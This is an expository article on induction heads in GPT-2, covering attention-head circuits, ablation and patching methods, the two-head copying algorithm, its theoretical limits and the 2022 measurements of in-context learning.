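# Induction heads in GPT-2 and the relation-swap tests used to teach circuit analysis

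## Transformers, attention heads and circuits

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated text. It picks out an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or a piece of one) and raises the probability of whatever came next there. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains several induction heads, and their effect is visible in its predictions. Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it puts far more probability on "athan", as Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Some part of the model has connected the last letter of the prompt with its first word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them,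 want to know which part made that connection and how to show that it did.

### From text to logits

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 and is trained only to predict the next token. At the start of a text, "Nathan" becomes two tokens, "N" and "athan", so the prompt can stop in the middle of the name.

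For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model, has 12 layers. Each consists of 12 attention heads, which makes 144 heads in all, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that at every position

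final vector = embedding + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLPs.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), whose *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of analysis, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds stays available to all later components unless one of them cancels it. For an investigator the sum is convenient, because one can take the final vector apart and work out how much each head contributed. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component, makes the bookkeeping less clean than the sum suggests.)

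At each position separately, an MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLPs at the final "N" can therefore use information from earlier in the prompt only if attention heads have already moved it there. Only the heads move information between positions, so the link from the last token back to "Nathan" must run through at least one of the 144 heads.

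After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small 100,000 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The logit of the right name ("Mary" here) exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", whereas the logit difference compares only the two names.

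### Inside an attention head

To compute what it writes at position i, an attention head first multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix W_Q, giving a query, a vector of 64 numbers. It also multiplies the residual stream at every position j up to and including i by a matrix W_K, giving each position a key of the same length. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score of that key's position. The head divides the scores by √64 and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The table of these weights, with a row for every i, is the head's attention pattern. In the *Main Demo Notebook* for TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this kind of work, a sentence of 33 tokens gives a 33 by 33 grid for each head, with one triangle empty because GPT-2 cannot attend to later positions.

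The rest is copying. The head multiplies the residual stream at each j by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value, averages the values with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, which brings it back to 768 numbers. That vector goes into the residual stream at i. In symbols, with xᵢ for the residual stream at position i and notation close to that of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

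outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ ( xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √64 )

The four matrices occur only in pairs, and Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on these pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. For a head in the first layer, multiplying these circuits with the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U gives two tables of token pairs. Leaving position aside, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, and W_U W_O W_V W_E gives the effect of attending to each earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The attention weights must add up to one, so each weight depends on the scores of the other tokens in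 the context as well as on its own entry in the first table.

The split can cause errors. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". What the head copies depends only on "keep", so it must raise both "mind" and "bay" in both places. This also makes the model more likely to predict "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in the weights of one-layer models.

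For the Nathan prompt, the QK circuit of an induction head has to produce a high score at the final "N" for the position of "athan", and the OV circuit has to turn the vector at that position into a higher logit for "athan". The OV circuit only has to copy the token. The QK circuit's task is harder because the embedding of "athan" contains no information about the token before it in this prompt. An earlier head has to add that information to the vector at "athan". The induction head can then use it, because in any layer after the first the vectors xⱼ already include the outputs of earlier heads.

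### Circuits

The word "circuit" in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" refers to part of a single head, but it more often means something larger. In *Zoom In* (2020), a paper on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues defined a circuit as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features, such as detectors for curves at different angles, and the weighted connections between them. Researchers who study language models usually use coarser graphs. Wang and colleagues treat whole heads, MLPs and embeddings as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 heads. Each matters only at certain tokens, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

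A behaviour must be defined before anyone can test the claim that a circuit produces it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, because the same component may do different things on different kinds of text. A circuit claim therefore applies to a particular set of prompts and may fail outside it. They also distinguish localisation, the search for the parts that matter, from working out what those parts compute. A researcher can identify the right heads without knowing how they work.

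### Observing, ablating and replacing

The easiest way to gather evidence about a component is to observe it. An investigator runs the model, records the attention patterns and checks which heads attend from the final "N" to "athan". Wang and colleagues used this method to find that certain late heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. This suggests that those heads help produce the answer, but a head can attend to a token without affecting it. Similarly, probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal values, can detect information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues stress that it takes an intervention to show that the model's output depends on that information.

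The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what changes. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and when the TransformerLens demo notebook sets the values of one first-layer head to zero, the model's loss on a sentence about language processing rises from 3.999 to 5.453. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 1.8% to about 0.4%.

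However, zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. The output on a given prompt equals the head's average over many prompts plus a deviation specific to that prompt. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation substitutes the average and so removes only the deviation. Later components may depend on the average as a constant background, as Wang and colleagues suspected when zero ablation gave them noisy results. GPT-2 seems unusually sensitive to the choice of method. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy that models lose on grammatical tests under the two methods. The losses correlate at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are close to zero in the first group but often not in GPT-2.

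Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. Every Mary-and-John sentence repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information at each position.

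Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt, chosen at random. The model actually produces such values, while a zero or an average may be unlike anything later layers ever receive. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers resample ablation for that reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead uses the term for substituting a value from a deliberately matched prompt. Rarer variants include the one in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which substitutes whichever constant damages the model's predictions least.

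The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy under mean ablation, but under zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six decisions in any such experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at all token positions or only some. Published circuits differ on nearly all of these decisions, so percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

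A small effect from ablating one component is also weak evidence that the component is idle, because others may compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that contributed most to predicting the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Similarly, removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit.

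Ablation tests whether a component matters. To find out what information the component carries, an investigator can use activation patching, which replaces its value with the value it takes on a second, carefully chosen prompt called the counterfactual. In the TransformerLens notebook, both prompts begin with John and Mary going to the store. The first ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "John", and the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4.276. The second has "John gave" in place of "Mary gave", and the same difference is −2.738. If moving one internal value between the two runs moves the logit difference much of the way from one figure to the other, that value carries information about who gave the milk. The verb-conjugation study applies the same method to grammar by switching the subject between singular and plural, which swaps the right and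 wrong verb forms.

A relation swap is a counterfactual prompt that changes which items are related to each other, or which relation is being asked about, and as little else as possible. For example, exchanging the surnames in "Michael Jordan met Anna Smith. Michael" gives "Michael Smith met Anna Jordan. Michael". The correct continuation changes from "Jordan" to "Smith", although both prompts contain the same words. The term is not standard in the literature, but the technique is familiar. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss questions about which of two animals is bigger, and suggest adding the same questions with "smaller". A component that just favours common words pushes towards the same animal in both versions, so its contribution cancels out on average, and what remains is more likely to be related to animal size.

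## The two-head copying algorithm found in 2021

Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads in models much simpler than GPT-2. They trained transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, so attention heads were the only components between the embedding and the unembedding. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer and keys of 64 numbers, like GPT-2 small. Apart from the softmax and layer normalisation, such a model only multiplies and adds matrices, so researchers can work out what a head does by multiplying its weights together, without running the model. The models are less realistic without MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

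### Copying with one layer

A model with no attention layers can only multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. It learns which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". With one attention layer, earlier tokens also influence the prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe that influence using skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token whose logit the first two change.

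In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. These heads attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. If "Ralph" occurs early in a text, the model becomes more likely to predict it again, but only after tokens that tend to precede a name in the training data, regardless of what came before "Ralph" the first time.

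Words that the tokenizer sometimes splits are a partial exception. "Ralph" is a single token with a space in front, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole word and raise the logit of "alph", which looks much like induction. This works because the whole-word token determines both pieces. A one-layer model can't use this method for two arbitrary tokens that appeared side by side earlier in the text, because no single token determines both.

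### The algorithm, position by position

The two-layer models contained heads that could continue arbitrary pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit as a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position. The later one, the induction head, uses that information to attend to a token based on what came before it, then copies that token.

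A toy model with invented weights illustrates the steps. Its vocabulary is S, A, B, C and D, in that order, where S marks the start of a text. Each token has a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so A is (0,1,0,0,0). The prompt is S A B C D A, at positions 0 to 5, and the correct next token is B.

The residual stream at each position has three blocks of five numbers, one each for the current token, the previous token, and the prediction. At the start, the embedding fills the current-token block and the other two contain zeros. At the end, the model takes its logits directly from the prediction block.

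In the first layer, the previous-token head's attention scores depend only on position. The position just before the current one gets a score of 20 and every other position gets 0, so the softmax puts almost all the weight on the previous position. The head's OV circuit copies the "token here" block from that position into the current position's "token before" block. At B, this block now contains the vector for A.

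In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last A by multiplying the "token here" block by 5, which gives (0,5,0,0,0). Its key at each position is the "token before" block. The dot product of query and key is therefore 5 at B, and 0 everywhere else. (The toy model leaves out the division by √64.)

| Position | Token here | Token before, after layer 1 | Score from the last A | Attention weight |
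| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | S (1,0,0,0,0) | S (1,0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A (0,1,0,0,0) | S (1,0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B (0,0,1,0,0) | A (0,1,0,0,0) | 5 | 0.967 |
| 3 | C (0,0,0,1,0) | B (0,0,1,0,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | D (0,0,0,0,1) | C (0,0,0,1,0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A (0,1,0,0,0) | D (0,0,0,0,1) | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5) ≈ 148.4 / 153.4 ≈ 0.967. The induction head's OV circuit then multiplies the "token here" blocks by 5, averages them with these weights and adds the result to the prediction block at the last A. The resulting logits are 4.84 for B, 0.07 for A and 0.03 for each of the other three tokens. A softmax over these logits gives B a probability of about 97%.

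If B is then added to the prompt, the same weights produce C, because the query is now B, the only matching key is at position 3, and the head copies the token there. The two heads can therefore continue a repeated passage token by token.

The start token S prevents a false match at position 0. Nothing precedes that position, but attention weights must sum to one, so the previous-token head attends to position 0 itself and records S as its own predecessor. If the prompt began with A, the head would record A as its own predecessor, and the induction head would produce a false match there.

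The toy model uses separate blocks for convenience. In a real residual stream, both kinds of information share one vector, so the previous-token head has to write in directions that later heads can distinguish from ordinary token embeddings. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this as a remapping, in which the head's OV circuit turns the embedding of A into a different vector that means "A came just before". Without the remapping, a later head could not distinguish a position that follows A from one that contains A.

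D has no earlier copy in the toy prompt, so every score there is 0. The induction head therefore spreads its attention weight evenly over the five tokens so far and raises all five logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When a token had no earlier copy, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the start token instead and had almost no effect.

If the current token has occurred several times with different successors, the toy head gives them equal weight. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, use a stricter definition of the task, in which the answer is the token after the most recent earlier copy. To meet that definition, the attention scores would also need to favour later positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly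 different construction.

The previous-token head attends one position back throughout the text, whether or not anything repeats. Only the induction head compares the current token with earlier ones. Some descriptions confuse these roles. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), for example, says that the previous-token head finds where a token appeared before and retrieves what followed it.

Neither head's weights contain anything specific to the pair "A B", so the algorithm should work on text unlike anything in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow which could not help. The induction heads attended to the correct positions.

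*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* gives figures for a similar two-layer model on prompts of the form A B C D A, where each letter stands for a random token. The model gave B an average probability of 6.4% and D 0.1%. The 6.4% is far below the toy model's 97%, but the real model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and other heads also affect its prediction. When the model received position embeddings without tokens, its previous-token head attended only to the preceding position, except at the first two positions. This supports the assumption that position alone can direct the first step.

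### Why a single layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B is the same whether A or C came before it, because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

For a model with one layer and one head, four prompts are enough to prove that the task is impossible. The right answer is B for "A B C D A" and "C D A B A", and D for "C B A D A" and "A D C B A". Let L be the logit of B minus the logit of D at the final position. Leaving layer normalisation aside,

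L = c + (Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ) / (Σⱼ wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the exponential of the attention score for position j, uⱼ is the effect that copying from position j would have on the logit difference, and c is the contribution of the final A's own embedding. Multiplying by Σⱼ wⱼ, which is always positive, leaves the sign of L unchanged and gives

Σⱼ wⱼ(uⱼ + c).

All four prompts end in the same token at the same position, so each term in this sum depends only on the token at position j. A correct model must produce a positive sum for both prompts with the answer B and a negative sum for both prompts with the answer D. But the two pairs contain the same tokens at each position, with one A and one C at position 1, one B and one D at position 2, and so on. The two sums in each pair must therefore add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative.

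The proof fails for a layer with several heads, because each head divides by its own total. Sanford and colleagues derived a limit that covers this case. For an input of n tokens, a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task only if the product of the number of heads h, the embedding dimension m and the bits of numerical precision p grows at least in proportion to n:

hmp = Ω(n).

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has k secret bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob has a number i and wants to know the i-th bit. Only Alice can send anything, and she doesn't know i, so her message must contain at least k bits for Bob to always get the right answer.

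They jointly build the input e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, in which Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The token after the earlier "?" is f_i, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs.

Bob can compute that output from a summary of Alice's half of the input, because in one layer each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average over positions. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of the values at her positions, which is m numbers, and their total attention weight. Bob combines this with his own half and runs the rest of the model. The message takes hmp bits, up to a constant factor, so hmp must be at least proportional to k, where n = 2k + 1.

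A second layer removes the obstacle because each eᵢ can affect the vector at fᵢ before the final "?" attends to it. Two layers with a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough if the vocabulary is no larger than n and the precision grows with log n. Sanford and colleagues are referring to the gap between log n and n when they call the one-layer requirement exponentially larger.

The theorem is about growth, though, so it does not rule out a large one-layer model doing the task on short texts. A layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads and dimension of 768, at 16 bits of precision, has an hmp of about 147,000, while GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem also doesn't establish what a model will learn in training. Sanford and colleagues cite *Birth of a Transformer* for experimental evidence that one-layer models were difficult to train on the task, while two-layer models could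 learn it.

In a harder, two-hop version of the task, the model has to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, then find what followed an earlier occurrence of that token. For "B D A B A", one hop from the last A leads to the second B, and another hop leads to D. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with k heads cannot solve the task with k + 1 hops. The proof uses an alternating sum, much like the comparison of the four prompts above.

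### Q-, K- and V-composition

When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, Elhage and colleagues call it composition. There are three kinds, one for each matrix with which a head takes input from the residual stream:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output helps form the later head's queries.
- In K-composition, it helps form the later head's keys.
- In V-composition, it helps form the values that the later head copies.

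Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. The induction circuit needs K-composition because information about A has to be in the key at B.

The mathematics follows from writing the residual stream at each position as a sum. Let eⱼ be the token embedding at position j and pⱼ the output of one first-layer head there. A second-layer head with QK circuit W_QK then gives position j this score from position i:

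(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀW_QK eⱼ + eᵢᵀW_QK pⱼ + pᵢᵀW_QK eⱼ + pᵢᵀW_QK pⱼ

The term eᵢᵀW_QK eⱼ compares the two tokens themselves, as a one-layer model would. The term eᵢᵀW_QK pⱼ is K-composition, because the earlier head's output appears only on the key side. The term pᵢᵀW_QK eⱼ is Q-composition. The last term combines both.

If the first-layer head attends to the previous token, then pⱼ is approximately W_OV eⱼ₋₁, where W_OV is that head's OV circuit. With tᵢ for the one-hot vector of the token at position i, the K-composition term becomes

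tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E.

W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount the term adds to the score when the row's token is the current token and the column's token is the one just before position j. For induction, the entries for identical tokens should be large. In the toy model, W is 5 times the identity matrix, so the score is 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

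Elhage and colleagues write the same term as Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W. The identity, Id, leaves information on the query side where it is. A^(h₋₁), the previous-token head's attention pattern, shifts information on the key side by one position, and W compares the query-side information with the shifted key-side information.

To find out which heads compose, they measured how strongly one head's output matrices overlap with another's input matrices. For K-composition the measure is

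‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they analysed, the results showed only one significant kind of composition: K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, and several induction heads in the second layer.

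That result was partly wrong. For some quantities, including eigenvalues, reordering the factors of a matrix product can save computing time without changing the answer. The team's software applied a similar shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid. The resulting calculation was close to what an induction head does with a previous-token head's output, so that connection stood out and others disappeared. In the corrected figures, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The minimal circuit therefore doesn't fully describe even this small model.

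V-composition instead makes two heads behave like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. For example, one head might move information from the subject of a clause to its verb, and the other might move it from there to the next clause. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Any head can combine with any head in a later layer, so the number of virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

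To see whether virtual heads mattered, the team recorded all attention patterns and reran the model with them fixed. First they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. They saved those outputs and inserted them in the next run, which added the effect of single heads. Repeating this step added the effect of pairs. The pairs reduced the loss only slightly, and most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer. The fixed patterns preserved the effects of Q- and K-composition throughout, so the result is not evidence against the importance of K-composition.

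### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues also wanted a test that would detect copying from the weights. For a head's OV circuit, the relevant table is the one from attended tokens to logits, M = W_U W_O W_V W_E. An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens v for which

Mv = λv,

where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. It might consist of all plural nouns, for example, or of different spellings of one word. A negative λ means that the mixture lowers its own logits. In the toy model M is 5 times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 5.

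A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. The copying heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which is how the team got the figure of 10 heads out of 12 for the one-layer model. The calculation takes little compute, even though the table M has 2.5 billion entries, because M passes through only 64 dimensions inside the head. Its non-zero eigenvalues are therefore those of a 64 by 64 matrix.

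In an induction head, M and the matrix W in the K-composition term should both have positive eigenvalues, M because the head copies what it attends to and W because the head matches identical tokens. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored close to the maximum on the test for both matrices.

One could object that this is circular, since the team picked these heads for their strong K-composition. Elhage and colleagues reply that strong composition only means that W is large, which gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in W and even less reason to expect them in M. Their reply seems right, although the test covers only a few heads in one model.

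Positive eigenvalues can mislead, however, because they guarantee copying only on average. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [ −1 −5 ; 1 4 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, both positive. Yet the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a strong effect for one token can hide the opposite effect for another.

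Elhage and colleagues considered other measures of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but found none that fully captured what they meant by the term. In somewhat larger models, for example, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms but doesn't reproduce any particular token.

MLPs add another difficulty, because the tables no longer describe everything that reaches a head or happens to its output. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

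### An alternative that uses positions

A model can also build an induction head without K-composition, by finding the position of the earlier A, adding one, and attending to the resulting position. Elhage and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic, by analogy with programs that work with memory addresses.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the steps. The first-layer head is now a duplicate-token head, which attends from the current token to an earlier copy of it. This head copies the earlier token's position embedding to the current position. The induction head uses that embedding in its query and compares it with the position embeddings in the keys. This is Q-composition because the first-layer head's output goes into the query.

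In the prompt S A B C D A, the duplicate-token head attends from the last A to position 1 and writes that position's embedding at the last A. Suppose that the embedding of position j is a point on a circle at an angle of 60j degrees, (cos 60j°, sin 60j°). To get from position 1 to position 2, the induction head's query matrix only has to rotate the vector by 60 degrees. The dot product of the rotated vector with the embedding of position j is cos(60(2 − j)°), which is largest at j = 2. Multiplied by 10, the scores for positions 0 to 5 are −5, 5, 10, 5, −5 and −10, and after the softmax B receives about 99% of the attention. From there the OV circuit copies B exactly as before. (A single circle repeats after six positions, so longer texts require several circles with different angles.)

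The two methods store the key information in different places. With K-composition, the vector at B contains the identity of the token before it. With Q-composition, the vector at the last A contains the position of the first A, and the vector at B doesn't need to contain anything about A.

Pointer arithmetic requires position information that heads can copy from one token to another. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained added position embeddings only when computing queries and keys, so their heads had no position information to copy. Rotary embeddings, a popular later method, also keep positions out of the residual stream. GPT-2's residual stream does contain positions, so in principle the model can use either induction algorithm.

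There is some evidence that GPT-2 uses both mechanisms, but the evidence for pointer arithmetic is thin. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports signs of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 and describes how it would work, but gives few details of the observations. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 small with path patching, which replaces only one component's influence on another along chosen connections. In their Mary-and-John sentences, the repeated token is "John" and the token after its first occurrence is "went".

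When Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the induction heads' keys at "went", the earlier heads that mattered most were 2.2 and 4.11 (head 2 in layer 2 and head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero). Both attend mainly to the previous token, as K-composition requires. *Talking Heads* (2024) also uses the connection from 4.11 to the induction head 5.5 as its example of K-composition in GPT-2. When they patched the inputs to the induction heads' queries at the second "John", Wang and colleagues found no significant effect from any earlier head. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use pointer arithmetic on these sentences, but it may still do so on other kinds of text.

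## How induction heads were measured and tied to in-context learning in 2022

Olsson and colleagues tested each head on a random sequence of tokens that repeats, and called it an induction head if it had two properties:

- Prefix matching: it attends from the current token to the token that followed an earlier copy of it.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The definition doesn't mention previous-token heads or K-composition, so a head that used pointer arithmetic would also qualify. Since a correction in September 2022, the published definition has described prefix matching as attention to tokens that "were followed by" the current token. This reverses the meaning, because in "A B … A" the head attends to B, which was preceded by A.

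Because the tokens are random, memorised word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" cannot explain the head's attention. Only the first copy of the sequence helps predict the next token.

### Scoring a head

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start token. A head's score is the average attention weight, over ten such sequences, that it gives to the token induction would predict.

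A recent version of the test appears in Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. It uses T = 50 random tokens followed by one repetition. With positions counted from zero and Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight from position i to position j,

induction score = (1 / (T − 1)) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₜ₊₁, where t = T and i runs from T to 2T − 2.

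Position i − T holds the earlier copy of the current token, and position i − T + 1 holds the token that followed it. In the sequence K M P Q K M P Q, where T = 4, the score is the average attention from the second K, M and P, at positions 4, 5 and 6, to the first M, P and Q, at positions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of 0.17. If the repeated block had 50 tokens instead of four, that head would score about 0.014, so a high score is much harder to get by accident on a long sequence.

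For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on each logit. They subtracted the average effect, set negative values to zero, and calculated how much of the remaining increase went to the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's. They mistakenly left the start token out of this test, which gave some heads unusually low scores. Both scores still agreed well with weight-based measures in small attention-only models.

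### Choosing a cut-off

Both scores vary continuously, so anyone who wants a list of induction heads has to decide where the list ends. Li and colleagues sort the heads by induction score and keep the top K, where

K = max( min(K_elbow, K₀.₁), K₀.₃ ).

K₀.₁ and K₀.₃ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. K_elbow is the rank at which the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply, taken as the point in the top 20% of ranks that is farthest from a straight line between the curve's first and last points. If 30 heads score above 0.1, 15 score above 0.3 and the bend is at rank 24, the rule keeps 24 heads. If the bend were at rank 10, the rule would keep 15, because it never drops a head that scores above 0.3.

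By this rule, the versions of GPT-2 small that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on particular tasks had 24 to 26 induction heads, about a sixth of the model's 144 heads. The rule can count a head that gives the predicted token little more than a tenth of its attention. A different cut-off would change the count, so the number of induction heads reported for a model means little without the rule used to count them.

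A high score on random tokens also doesn't mean that a head matters for a given task. Li and colleagues compared their induction heads with the heads that a fast approximation to activation patching selected for each task. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was greatest for a dataset of conversational questions, where their percentages imply that 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the 109 selected. A random choice of 109 heads would include about 18. For film reviews, only 2 of the 24 were among the 80 selected heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

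Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how completely the definition describes the heads it finds in two-layer attention-only models, and reported the results in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact matches of the form "A B … A" recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%. These rules therefore missed the attention responsible for about a quarter of the induction head's effect. In another comment, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported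 probable induction heads in GPT-2, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### In-context learning as a difference in loss

Once Olsson and colleagues could find induction heads in any model, they could study what the heads contribute to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better by using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure this ability in two main ways. One is to test few-shot learning by giving the model a few worked examples of a task, such as translations, followed by a new case. The other is to compare the model's loss at different positions in ordinary text, because a model that uses its context well should predict late tokens better than early ones.

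Olsson and colleagues chose the second approach because it doesn't depend on a choice of task. Their score is

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50,

averaged over many texts of 512 tokens. The score is negative when the model does better later on, but they usually give its size without the sign. Loss here uses natural logarithms, and its unit is the nat. An improvement of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49.

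The measure counts any benefit from extra context, including clues about the topic and repeated names, so it doesn't isolate the ability to learn a task from examples. Later experiments addressed more directly whether induction heads drive few-shot learning.

### The change during training

The study followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 versions of each small model, but only 14 or 15 of each of the six larger models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

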